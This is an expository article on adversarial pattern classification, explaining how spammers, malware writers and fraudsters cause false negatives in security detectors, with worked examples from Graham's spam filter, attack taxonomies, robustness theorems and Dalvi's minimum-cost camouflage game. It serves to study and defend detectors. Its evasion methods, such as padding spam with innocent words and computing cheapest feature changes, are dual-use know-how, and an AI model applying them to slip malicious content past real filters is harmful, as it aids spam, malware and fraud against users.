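# Adversarial Pattern Classification: How Adversaries Cause False Negatives in Security Detectors

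## The setting: a classifier whose inputs an adversary can change

Adversarial pattern classification is the study of classifiers that separate malicious inputs from legitimate ones while people try to get the malicious ones past them. Spam filters, antivirus programs and payment fraud checks all work in this setting. Such a classifier is called a detector, and the adversary is the person or program that chooses or changes malicious inputs in response to it. The adversary usually wants a false negative, which is a malicious input that the detector labels legitimate.

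In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game and showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a simple filter while leaving it readable. Lowd and Meek soon showed the same. Spammers had already found this out, and were misspelling telltale words and padding their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the text inside attached images, where text-based filters could not detect it. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, similar to the noise in CAPTCHAs.

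### From an input to a decision

A typical detector measures an input, turns the measurements into a score and compares the score with a threshold. The spam filter in Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) is an example simple enough to work through by hand.

The filter splits a message, headers included, into tokens, which are words and word-like strings. The record of which tokens occur is the message's feature vector, and nothing else about the message affects the result. To learn what the tokens are worth, Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. If a token occurs *b* times in the spam and *g* times in the legitimate mail, its spam probability is roughly

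p = (b / 4000) / (b / 4000 + 2g / 4000)

Graham doubled *g* to protect legitimate mail. A token with 40 occurrences in spam and 4 in legitimate mail gets a spam probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.002), or about 0.83. The filter keeps every token's probability between 0.01 and 0.99 and assigns 0.4 to tokens absent from the training mail. The method relies on new mail resembling the training mail, which is the stationarity assumption.

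When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie farthest from 0.5 and combines them:

score = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

A message that scores above 0.9 counts as spam. With this rule Graham missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and lost no legitimate mail.

An adversary can exploit this formula because a token at 0.01 exactly cancels a token at 0.99. If eight of the fifteen tokens are at 0.99 and seven are at 0.01, the message scores 0.99 and the filter blocks it. Replacing one of the 0.99 tokens with a 0.01 token lowers the score to 0.01. Graham printed a spam that got through this way by luck. It advertised web hosting, and twelve of its fifteen tokens, including "perl", "python" and his own first name, were typical of his legitimate mail.

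Under Graham's scoring rule, a spammer can deliberately beat such a filter by bringing a message's score under the threshold. Graham argued that spammers would have to go further and make their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail. But the spammer must also know which words count as innocent for that recipient, and Graham's filter learned those from his private mail.

Apache SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, instead applies a long list of rules and adds up the points of every rule that matches. Its *Adjusting Rule Scores* works through a real spam message that scored 1.3 points against a threshold of 9. The rule that added the most points matched a run of exclamation marks in the subject line.

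### Two errors and one threshold

In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) follow the usual security convention that "positive" means malicious. A false positive is therefore a legitimate input that the detector labels malicious. Researchers in biometrics call the opposite error, the false negative, a false acceptance.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more malicious inputs but also flags more legitimate ones. Graham spent six months writing rules by hand before he tried statistics, and he found that each tightening of the rules brought more false positives. He judged that, for most users, losing a legitimate message is ten times worse than receiving a spam. Apache SpamAssassin's documentation calls the default threshold of 5 points "quite aggressive" and recommends 8 or 10 to internet providers, who filter for many people at once. *SpamAssassin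 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, a page of test results for version 3.2.0, recommends a threshold at which false positives are much rarer than false negatives. Designers thus accept some false negatives before any adversary has reacted to the detector.

The pressure to keep the threshold high is even stronger when malicious inputs are rare. For example, a scanner might check 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious. If it detects 90% of the malicious files and has a false positive rate of 1%, it raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. If lowering the threshold raises detection to 99% and the false positive rate to 5%, the scanner catches 90 more malicious files but raises 39,960 more false alarms, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. For 90% of alarms to be real at the original detection rate, the false positive rate would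 have to fall to about 0.01%.

People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated the effect for a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false, and the person on duty soon stops checking them. Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. He assumed the intrusion figures and relied on studies of power stations and paper mills to estimate what operators will tolerate, but the arithmetic holds wherever malicious inputs are rare. In spam filtering, where malicious inputs are common,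 the harm of losing a legitimate message is a bigger reason to keep the threshold high.

Rarity also makes false negatives easy to miss. The scanner in the example passes 989,110 files, only 100 of which are malicious. A scanner that never raised an alarm would still label 99.9% of all scanned files correctly. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, named this imbalance and the presence of an adversary as the two problems that ordinary testing handles badly in security.

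### What the adversary can change and what she must preserve

The adversary cannot simply send a legitimate input, because the input must still serve her purpose. Each change she makes may leave it less effective. This loss of effectiveness, together with the effort of making the change, is the manipulation cost.

A spammer writes the whole body of the message. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) points out that she cannot fully control its route or arrival time. She also cannot control the lines that mail relays add. Her message must keep a pitch that somebody will answer, and Graham put the response to spam at 15 per million at best, so a weaker pitch can put her out of business.

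Malware writers can rewrite or pad a program, for instance with instructions that never run, but the program must still do its damage. Similarly, a network intruder can reach the same goal through a different sequence of system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system), but the exploit must still work and the traffic must still reach the target machine.

A phishing page imitates a bank or a shop to collect passwords. Its maker can crop, mask or blur the images on it, as long as victims still believe the page is real. In payment fraud, a thief with a stolen card number can choose the amount, shop and time of a purchase, but she must receive the goods or the money. An impostor at a biometric login can present a fingerprint cast in a plastic-like material, a mask, or a video of someone else's face, but the fake must be close enough to the stored print or face for the system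 to accept it.

### A taxonomy of attacks

Barreno, Nelson and their co-authors at Berkeley classified the possible attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), and most later work starts from their scheme. It has three axes: whether the adversary influences the detector's training, what kind of failure she causes, and how specific she is about which inputs the detector gets wrong. The longer 2010 paper illustrates the scheme with spam, roughly as follows.

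| | Loss of integrity (false negatives) | Loss of availability (the system becomes unusable) |
|---|---|---|
| **At the time of use** | A spammer rewords a message until the filter passes it. | A spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, and the bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. |
| **During training** | A spammer sends harmless messages made of the words of a coming campaign, and the filter learns to pass them. | A spammer sends messages full of everyday words, and the filter learns to block normal mail. |

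Each of these attacks can be targeted or indiscriminate. A targeted adversary wants to deliver or block one particular message. An indiscriminate adversary is satisfied with any success, so she has more chances, although a burst of trial messages may reveal her. Barreno and colleagues treat this distinction as a continuum.

The top left cell is evasion, where the adversary changes her own input but does not interfere with training. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that most known attacks on spam filters in use were evasion. The right-hand column also matters for false negatives. Huang and colleagues observe that someone whose filter keeps blocking legitimate mail is likely to switch it off, which lets all spam through.

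Huang and colleagues also added privacy violations as a third kind of failure, in which the adversary uses the detector's outputs to extract confidential information about its training data.

The vocabulary has changed since. The Berkeley group called attacks on training "causative" and all others "exploratory". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now publishes a standard terminology. Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, shares its title with the 2011 paper. It divides attacks into training-time attacks, which include poisoning, and deployment-time attacks, which include evasion. It calls the failures "integrity violation", "availability breakdown" and "privacy compromise". Biggio and Roli equate causative attacks with poisoning and exploratory attacks with evasion.

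That is close enough for most purposes, but the terms do not match exactly. "Exploratory" also covered probing a detector merely to learn about it, which in NIST's scheme can be a privacy attack. NIST's "poisoning" includes tampering with the model's parameters as well as its training data. For NIST, an integrity violation is any forced error that serves the adversary, so a merchant who gets a filter to block one order sent to a rival would seem to qualify, even though the error is a false positive. The 2019 textbook that contains the chapter *A Framework for Secure Learning* still uses both older terms as part titles.

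In work on image recognition, "targeted" often means that the adversary chooses which wrong label the classifier gives, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. A detector has only two labels, so a malicious input can be misclassified in only one way. "Targeted" here therefore has the Berkeley meaning of aiming at particular inputs.

### The adversary model: goal, knowledge and capability

Because the taxonomy doesn't indicate how hard an attack is, researchers also state an adversary model, a set of assumptions about what the adversary wants, knows and can do.

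The goal comes mostly from the taxonomy, with one refinement by Cárdenas and Baras. They distinguish an adversary who wants to ruin the detector's measured performance from one who only wants to avoid detection herself. A spammer is normally the second kind, because she gains nothing if the filter also misses other people's spam.

Biggio and Roli divide the adversary's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows all four. In a typical gray-box attack, she knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the data or the parameters. She can then gather similar data, train a surrogate model to stand in for the detector, and test her changes on it. In a black-box attack, she can do little more than submit inputs and see the detector's labels or, sometimes, its scores.

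Biggio and Roli doubt that a black-box adversary is ever completely ignorant of the detector. For example, some malware detectors run a program and monitor what it does. Adding code that never runs does not help evade such a detector, so the adversary must at least find out what kind of feature the detector uses.

A tester must decide how much knowledge to assume the adversary has. Huang and colleagues generally assume that she knows the learning algorithm, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They also warn that assuming she knows everything can lead to overly pessimistic results. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a way to test the worst case. A false negative rate from a strong white-box attack is therefore better read as an upper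 bound than as a prediction.

The NIST report lists six adversary capabilities: control over the training data, its labels, the model, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, and the ability to send queries. Evasion requires control over the inputs, and black-box evasion also requires queries. Huang and colleagues ask for more detail about which features the adversary can set freely, which she can only influence, and which she cannot affect. They also distinguish an adversary who may insert a few inputs of any kind from one who may make small changes to many inputs. Cárdenas and Baras consider a weaker adversary who cannot change her inputs and can only decide how often to attack.

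A full model might describe a spammer who wants any version of one sales pitch delivered. She knows that the filter scores words, but not what the scores are. She can rewrite the body but not the relay lines, and she can send 200 test messages to her own account. Without the test account, the same filter may have a very different false negative rate.

### Kinds of evidence

A false negative rate means little without the adversary model behind it, and different kinds of evidence inform different parts of that model.

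Mathematical theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how many queries an adversary needs to find an input that evades detection. Experiments on feature vectors measure how quickly detection falls as the adversary changes more feature values, but they don't test whether a real file or message could have those values and still work as intended. Experiments on working malware and web pages address that question. Tests of defences can show whether a protected detector still detects attacks once the adversary knows about the protection.

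Unlike any of these, observing detectors in use shows what adversaries actually do, but only for inputs that someone later recognised as malicious. Incident reports can show that a particular evasion happened and what harm it did, and surveys can show which attacks practitioners have met and which they prepare for. Neither can show how often evasion happens, because nobody knows how many evasions went unnoticed.

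## Theory: how an adversary differs from random noise

### The stationarity assumption

Designers usually estimate a detector's error rates by cross-validation. They split labelled inputs into, say, ten parts, train the detector on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. They take the average error over the ten tests as their estimate of the error in use.

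The estimate depends on the stationarity assumption, which Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, write as two equations. Let Y be the class of an input, legitimate (L) or malicious (M), and let X be its feature vector. Then

p_use(Y) = p_design(Y)

p_use(X | Y) = p_design(X | Y)

In words, the share of malicious inputs and the distribution of feature vectors within each class both stay the same. Cross-validation cannot check this, because all ten parts come from the same collection, which contains no message that a spammer wrote in response to the finished filter.

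Cárdenas and Baras warn that the first thing an attacker will do is break the assumptions behind a classifier. Designers had borrowed their test methods from fields without attackers. For example, Cárdenas and Baras point out that the news stories in Reuters-21578, a standard collection for testing text classifiers, were not written to evade classification.

Noise can also break the assumption, as when a fingerprint reader gets dirty or a scanner adds specks to a page. But an adversary's changes differ from noise in several ways, each of which makes false negatives more likely than a test with noise would suggest.

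### Four differences

**An adversary chooses changes for their effect on the detector's decision.** Random noise alters features regardless of how the detector weighs them. In Graham's spam filter, one well-chosen swap of tokens could get a message through, whereas a random typing error would probably hit a word outside the fifteen the filter uses to classify the message.

**An adversary's changes depend on the classifier.** Suppose one spam filter scores words and another scores link addresses. Typing errors would be the same for both, but a spammer would send them different messages. Ordinary concept drift, such as new slang or Christmas shopping, also happens whichever detector is in place. Retraining on recent data is a common response to drift, but an adversary responds to the retrained detector by changing the malicious inputs again.

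Drift and adversarial attacks also call for different tests. Biggio and colleagues point out that evaluators studying drift want to know whether a classifier recovers quickly after a change, while those studying security want to find the most relevant attacks before deployment. A filter that recovers within a day may do well on a drift test and still let through a campaign that lasts an afternoon.

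Cárdenas and Baras extend the point with an example from wireless networks. Devices that share a radio channel are supposed to wait a random time before sending, but a cheat's device waits less. The distribution of honest waiting times is known or can be learned from data. The cheat can change her distribution at will during the test, so Cárdenas and Baras look for the worst one she could choose rather than trust machine learning to estimate it.

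**An evasion attack changes only the malicious class.** The distribution p(X | M) changes while p(X | L) stays the same, so the false positive rate from cross-validation may remain accurate after the false negative rate has become worthless. The scanner in the previous section raised 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. If adversaries cut the correct alarms to 500, the total falls by less than 4%, which the operator could easily overlook. Random noise strong enough to do the same damage would probably disturb legitimate files as well, and their owners would complain.

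**The adversary can try again.** Noise strikes an input once. A spammer whose message fails can discard it and send another version.

### Why a chosen change can be so much smaller

For linear classifiers, the advantage of choosing a change has an exact size. A linear classifier with d features computes the score

f(x) = w · x + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. It labels an input malicious if the score is positive. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary.

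In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) define two kinds of robustness. They measure the size of a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features.

- The robustness of an input x to adversarial change is the length of the shortest change r that alters its label: Δ_adv(x) = min ‖r‖ such that f(x) f(x + r) ≤ 0.
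- Its robustness to random noise, Δ_ε(x), is the greatest length at which a change in a random direction alters the label with probability at most ε.

Averaging each quantity over all inputs gives the robustness of the classifier, ρ_adv or ρ_ε. For a linear classifier the shortest route to the boundary runs along the weight vector, so Δ_adv(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for any ε below 1/12,

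√d / √(2 ln(2/ε)) × ρ_adv ≤ ρ_ε ≤ √d / √(1 − 12ε) × ρ_adv

With ε at 1%, robustness to noise is thus between 0.31 and 1.07 times √d times the robustness to adversarial change.

The square root comes from how a random vector's length is spread across its dimensions. If a random vector in d dimensions has length 1, the squares of its components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a typical component is about 1/√d. The same is true of its component along any fixed direction, including the weight vector's. Nearly all of a random change is therefore in directions that don't affect the score.

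Suppose a detector has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01, so its weight vector has length 1. A malicious input lies at distance 1 from the boundary. If the adversary lowers each feature by 0.01, each change lowers the score by 0.0001, and together they lower it by 1. The total change has length 1, and the input reaches the boundary.

Now suppose the changes to the features are random. About half raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. A random change of length η shifts the score by an amount that is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of η/100. A normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time, so a random change needs a length of 100/2.33, or about 43, to cross the boundary that often. This alters a typical feature by 0.43 instead of 0.01. At length 10, ten times the length of the chosen change, a random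 change succeeds less than once in 10²² attempts.

The theory fits a small experiment in the same paper. Fawzi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten fours from fives, scaling each image to length 1. For a linear classifier, the average adversarial change had length 0.08, and the average random change at the 1% level had length 0.97, 12 times as long. With 784 pixels, the calculation above also predicts a ratio of √784/2.33, or 12. Two polynomial classifiers, which have curved boundaries, had ratios of 10 to 11.

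The factor of √d does not always apply, however. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other measures of a change's size, such as the largest change to any single feature. By this measure, the gap almost disappears when the classifier uses only one feature. If the adversary must change that feature by 1 to cross the boundary, uniform noise that changes every feature by up to 1.02 crosses it 1% of the time. For weights that point in a random direction, the factor is again of order √d. The gap also narrows if the noise varies mostly along the weight vector.

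### When the adversary controls only some directions

Few adversaries can change every dimension of an input. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies a "semi-random" case in which m of the d dimensions are chosen at random and the adversary finds the smallest change within them that fools the classifier. For a linear classifier, this change is about √(d/m) times as long as the one she would need if she controlled all d dimensions.

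An adversary who controls m random directions out of d can push only along the part of the unit weight vector that lies within them, which has a length of about √(m/d). In the example with 10,000 features, controlling 2,500 random directions raises the perturbation length she needs from 1 to 2, and controlling only 100, or 1%, raises it to about 10. That is still less than a quarter of the length blind noise needs to succeed 1% of the time, so restricting an adversary to a small share of the directions protects the detector less than one might expect.

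A real adversary's directions, however, depend on which features she controls. A spammer controls particular features, such as the words in the body, and her chances of evading the filter depend on how much weight it gives them. If the 100 features she controls carry 81% of the squared weight, she needs a change of length 1/√0.81, or about 1.1. If they carry none of it, no change to them will get her past the filter. The random case falls between these extremes and is a poor guide to any particular detector.

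### Zero error and almost no robustness

A classifier can have a low error rate even when inputs lie close to its decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues showed this in 2015 with an artificial set of square images, each containing a single line that is vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical images and darker by a in the horizontal ones.

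Take images of 50 by 50 pixels, so that d is 2,500, and set a to 0.002. In a vertical image the background has the value 0.002 and the line has the value 1.002. In a horizontal image the values are −0.002 and 0.998. A linear classifier can add up all the pixels, divide by 50 and subtract 1:

f(x) = (x₁ + … + x₂₅₀₀) / 50 − 1

Every vertical image scores 0.1 and every horizontal image scores −0.1. The classifier labels all 100 possible images correctly, yet it does not use the direction of the line. Darkening each pixel of a vertical image by 0.002, a change of total length 0.1 that nobody would notice, brings the image to the decision boundary. Random noise must be at least 15 times as long to change the label even 1% of the time, so a test with modest noise would also find no errors.

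No other linear classifier does better here. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes, the average distance from a data point to its boundary is at most half the distance between the class averages, a limit of 0.1 in this case. For images of 2 by 2 pixels, they gave a more flexible, quadratic classifier that does better. It compares neighbouring pixels and so responds to the line's direction. It also makes no errors, and its robustness is about 0.71 however small a is.

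Many detectors could have the same weakness. Any feature that separates the classes in the training data lowers the measured error, even if it is unrelated to what makes an input malicious. If the spam in a collection happens to come from one mailing program, a filter can score very well by recognising that program, and the spammer can then evade the filter by switching to another.

### How retries compound

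If each independent variant of a malicious input passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of k variants passes is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each variant independently has a 1% chance of evading the detector, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting at least one through with ten variants, 63% with 100, and 95% with 300. A false negative rate of 1% may therefore be good protection against a thief who gets a single attempt but poor protection against a spammer who can try many variants and needs only one to get through.

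The formula assumes that variants succeed or fail independently, which may not be true of variants of one message. If the same web address triggers the filter every time, all 100 variants fail together. An adversary who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. She may also succeed less often because, as Barreno and colleagues noted, a burst of trial messages can reveal her.

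Blind retries rarely succeed when the changes are small and the input has many dimensions. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this on image classifiers. In one set of experiments, they trained small neural networks to separate pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. Deliberately chosen changes fooled the networks on about 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of those images, limiting the length of each change to a multiple of the length of the shortest successful attack they had found.

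| Maximum length of the random changes | Images for which any of 2,000 tries succeeded |
|---|---|
| 2 times the chosen change | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 41% |

Two large networks trained on ImageNet were tested on images with about 150,000 values each. At ten times the length, 2,000 tries succeeded on only 2.5% of images for one network and 1.4% for the other.

Random changes ten times as long as the adversary's fooled the CIFAR-10 networks more often than they would have if the decision boundaries were flat. With a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, random changes would have to be about 17 times as long as the shortest adversarial change for one success to be expected in 2,000 tries. Either the boundaries bend around the images or the attack often failed to find the shortest change.

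The experiment shows that a detector can withstand thousands of small random changes and still fail against a smaller change chosen to fool it. It does not measure how often a spammer's retries succeed when she rewrites her whole message, because those changes are much larger than the ones tested.

### The case for a link between noise and adversaries

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the problems of noise and adversaries are closely linked. Using the same geometry in the opposite direction, they reason that if a classifier sometimes errs under heavy noise, a much smaller, deliberately chosen change must be able to fool it.

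Their noise is Gaussian, meaning that it adds to each feature an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ. If a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an input, the distance from the original input to the nearest error is exactly

distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In a space of 3,072 dimensions a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, or 24 times as far. On this view nearby errors are what one should expect from a classifier that is imperfect under noise, and there is no need to suppose that its boundary has a strange shape.

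Neural networks are not linear, but the formula's predictions were close for most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that Ford and colleagues tested. One ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024.

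There is also a theorem for classifiers with boundaries of any shape. If the error rate μ under Gaussian noise is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for the classifier. The theorem does not bound the distance from the clean original to an error. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had earlier explored a related idea on a simple artificial dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*.

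If the link holds, noise is an easy way to check defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none reduced errors under noise. They also found an exception to the link in a network trained on adversarial versions of handwritten digits, whose boundary was not close to flat. It had become more robust to small chosen changes but did no better under noise.

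The results of Sutton and colleagues are mostly compatible with those of Ford and colleagues, because the two groups used different amounts of noise. Sutton and colleagues used noise up to ten times as long as the chosen change and saw few errors in the highest dimensions. Ford and colleagues increased the noise until 1% of the noisy copies were misclassified, which for a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions takes noise 24 times as long as the chosen change. The two groups do disagree about training on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to chosen changes, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement and a large loss of accuracy.

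### Theory from 2026

Newer theory supports a link between the two kinds of error but also shows where it gives out. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compare a classifier under attack with the best possible classifier when there is no attack. They call the extra error the adversarial excess risk, E_r, where r is the greatest length of change the adversary may make. E₀ is the same quantity without an attack. B_r is the probability that an input lies within r of a point with a different label. For every classifier and every distribution,

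½ (E₀ + B_r) ≤ E_r ≤ E₀ + B_r

Ordinary testing measures only the part of this due to E₀. In the line images, E₀ is zero, but B_r jumps from 0 to 1 once r exceeds 0.1.

Earlier work by Xing and colleagues covers random changes and attacks fixed without reference to the trained classifier. The error these add shrinks faster, as r shrinks, than the error added by attacks tailored to the classifier. In one case that both theories cover, where the probability of a class varies fairly smoothly and a moderate share of inputs is ambiguous, the added error is proportional to r^1.5 for a fixed attack and r^0.75 for a tailored one. At r = 0.01 these powers are 0.001 and 0.03, though the constants in front of them are unknown. More training data does not remove the error added by tailored attacks, which in the worst case remains even if the designer knows the true distribution of the data.

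The square root of the dimension also appears in a result about convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that when the weights are random, a change of about ‖x‖/√d is usually enough to flip the label of an input x with d features, and that a single step along the gradient finds it. With 10,000 features, that change is around 1% of ‖x‖, up to a constant factor. The theorem does not cover trained networks, but it suggests that the weakness need not come from anything peculiar in the training data.

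### How far the link carries over to security

Ford and colleagues assume that noise leaves the correct label unchanged. This is reasonable for images, because a grainy photograph of a panda still shows a panda. But a program with randomly altered bytes will often crash, leaving no working malware for the detector to miss, so the error rate under such noise is a poor measure of evasion.

Another problem is that the link concerns errors close to the original input, while an adversary in security is limited by the effort a change takes and the need to keep the input working. A nearby error may not correspond to any program that runs, while a distant one may take her no effort to reach. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) formally separates where errors lie within a given amount of change from whether a particular procedure for making changes can reach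 them. A classifier may have many nearby errors that a given procedure never finds.

Random testing can still show that a detector can be evaded. A tester can produce random variants of a malicious input that still work, by rewording a message or adding unused code, and count how many the detector misses. If it misses 1% of them, an adversary with the same tools can succeed just by trying repeatedly, and will probably succeed sooner by choosing variants deliberately. If it misses none, the tester has learned much less, as the experiments by Sutton and colleagues show.

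### What the theorems assume

The results with √d assume that the boundary is flat, or nearly flat, around the input. Fawzi and colleagues extended them to curved boundaries in a 2016 paper, but the smaller the share of dimensions the adversary controls, the flatter the boundary must be. The theorems don't cover boundaries with many corners, which detectors built from yes-or-no rules can have.

They also measure the best possible change, which requires knowledge of the classifier. In the linear example, an adversary who works from a surrogate changes the input along the surrogate's weight vector. If that vector is at 60 degrees to the true weight vector, only half the length of her change is in the true direction, so she needs a change of length 2 instead of 1. At 90 degrees, her change has no effect on the true classifier's score.

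Other theorems make assumptions about the data. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if each class is spread widely enough over the space of possible inputs, nearly every input can be made adversarial by a small change. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) checked this by shrinking the same photographs to a range of sizes. As the resolution rose, the real classes occupied an exponentially shrinking part of the space, so the theorem's guarantee weakened, yet attacks became easier. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

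The worked example also lets every feature change by a tiny amount, which is impossible when a feature records only whether a word occurs. Suppose all 10,000 features are like this, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and half of the possible flips would lower the score. The adversary now needs 100 chosen flips to lower the score by 1. If she flipped features at random, she would need about 2,400 flips for a 1% chance of lowering it that much. Choosing the flips still gives her a large advantage, but 100 altered words may be too many for a short message.

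Finally, the theorems use the length of a change to measure how much it burdens the adversary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, defines a classifier as robust only with respect to a stated measure and a stated limit. Euclidean length is a poor measure for spam. A spammer can easily make a long change by pasting a page of innocent text below her advertisement, but the short change of deleting the link to her shop would make the message useless to her.

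## Theory: detection as a game between classifier and adversary

A game model measures a change by its cost to the adversary instead of its length, and compares that cost with what she gains from a false negative. It also lets the detector's designer anticipate the adversary's changes. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) set out the model that most later ones start from.

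### Two players and their payoffs

The players are the classifier and the adversary. For each input, the classifier receives a payoff U_C(label, class) that depends on the label it assigns and the input's true class. In one version of the spam experiment below, a correct label is worth 1, a missed spam −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. Measuring a feature may also have a cost, which is negligible for spam, but Dalvi and colleagues expected it to matter in fields such as counter-terrorism, where measuring takes staff and expensive equipment.

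The adversary receives U_A(L, M) when a malicious input passes as legitimate, and the lower amount U_A(M, M) when the classifier catches it. Evasion therefore gains her

ΔU_A = U_A(L, M) − U_A(M, M)

The adversary weighs this gain, ΔU_A, against the cost of manipulating her input. Changing feature i from xᵢ to v costs Wᵢ(xᵢ, v), and the total cost is the sum over all changed features. She cannot alter legitimate inputs. If the classifier would already pass her input, she leaves it unchanged. Otherwise she looks for the lowest-cost change that gets it through, and makes it only if it costs less than ΔU_A.

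Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every change either has a cost of one unit or is impossible. But finding it requires the exact probability of every possible input, and with general costs the search is computationally infeasible. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ (a 309-digit number) ways of labelling them.

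The players therefore move in turn. The classifier is first trained as if no adversary existed. The adversary then finds her best response to it, and the classifier finds its best response to her strategy.

### The cheapest camouflage

The initial classifier is naive Bayes, a standard method for spam that treats the features as independent of one another within each class. Its score is the logarithm of the odds that an input is malicious:

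LO(x) = ln [P(M) / P(L)] + Σᵢ ln [P(xᵢ | M) / P(xᵢ | L)]

The classifier labels the input malicious if this score exceeds a threshold T set by the payoffs:

T = ln { [U_C(L, L) − U_C(M, L)] / [U_C(M, M) − U_C(L, M)] }

With the payoffs above, the fraction is (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5, so the filter blocks a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not. If the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 1,000 instead of 10, the odds that the message is spam must exceed 500 to 1.

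The adversary has to close the gap between score and threshold, gap(x) = LO(x) − T. Changing feature i to the value v lowers the score by

gᵢᵥ = ln [P(xᵢ | M) / P(xᵢ | L)] − ln [P(v | M) / P(v | L)]

Let δᵢᵥ be 1 if she makes this change and 0 if she does not. Her problem is then an integer program:

minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) δᵢᵥ

subject to Σ gᵢᵥ δᵢᵥ ≥ gap(x), with at most one new value for each feature

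Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage of x.

Suppose the gap is 5 and three changes are available. Change A lowers the score by 3 and costs 2, while B and C each lower it by 2 and cost 1. An adversary who always takes the best reduction per unit of cost starts with B and C. Together they lower the score by only 4, so she must add A, for a total cost of 4. The best choice is A with either B or C, which lowers the score by exactly 5 and costs 3.

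Dynamic programming finds this choice without trying every combination. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least w using only the first i changes. The adversary either skips change i or makes it, so

F(i, w) = min { F(i − 1, w), costᵢ + F(i − 1, w − reductionᵢ) }

A reduction of zero or less costs nothing, and a positive reduction with no changes available is impossible.

| Changes available | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 | w = 5 |
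|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | impossible | impossible |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last entry is the answer. If evasion gains the adversary 4, she accepts a loss of 3 and sends the camouflaged version. If it gains her only 2.5, she sends the original, and the classifier catches it.

The method first rounds scores to a grid, because real scores are not whole numbers. The adversary can make the grid as fine as it likes. The amount of computation is proportional to the gap, measured in grid steps, times the total number of values the features can take. The adversary can skip the search when a lower bound on the cost of closing the gap exceeds the gain. For example, if no change reduces the score by more than 2 per unit of cost, closing a gap of 5 costs at least 2.5, so an adversary who would gain only 2 need not search.

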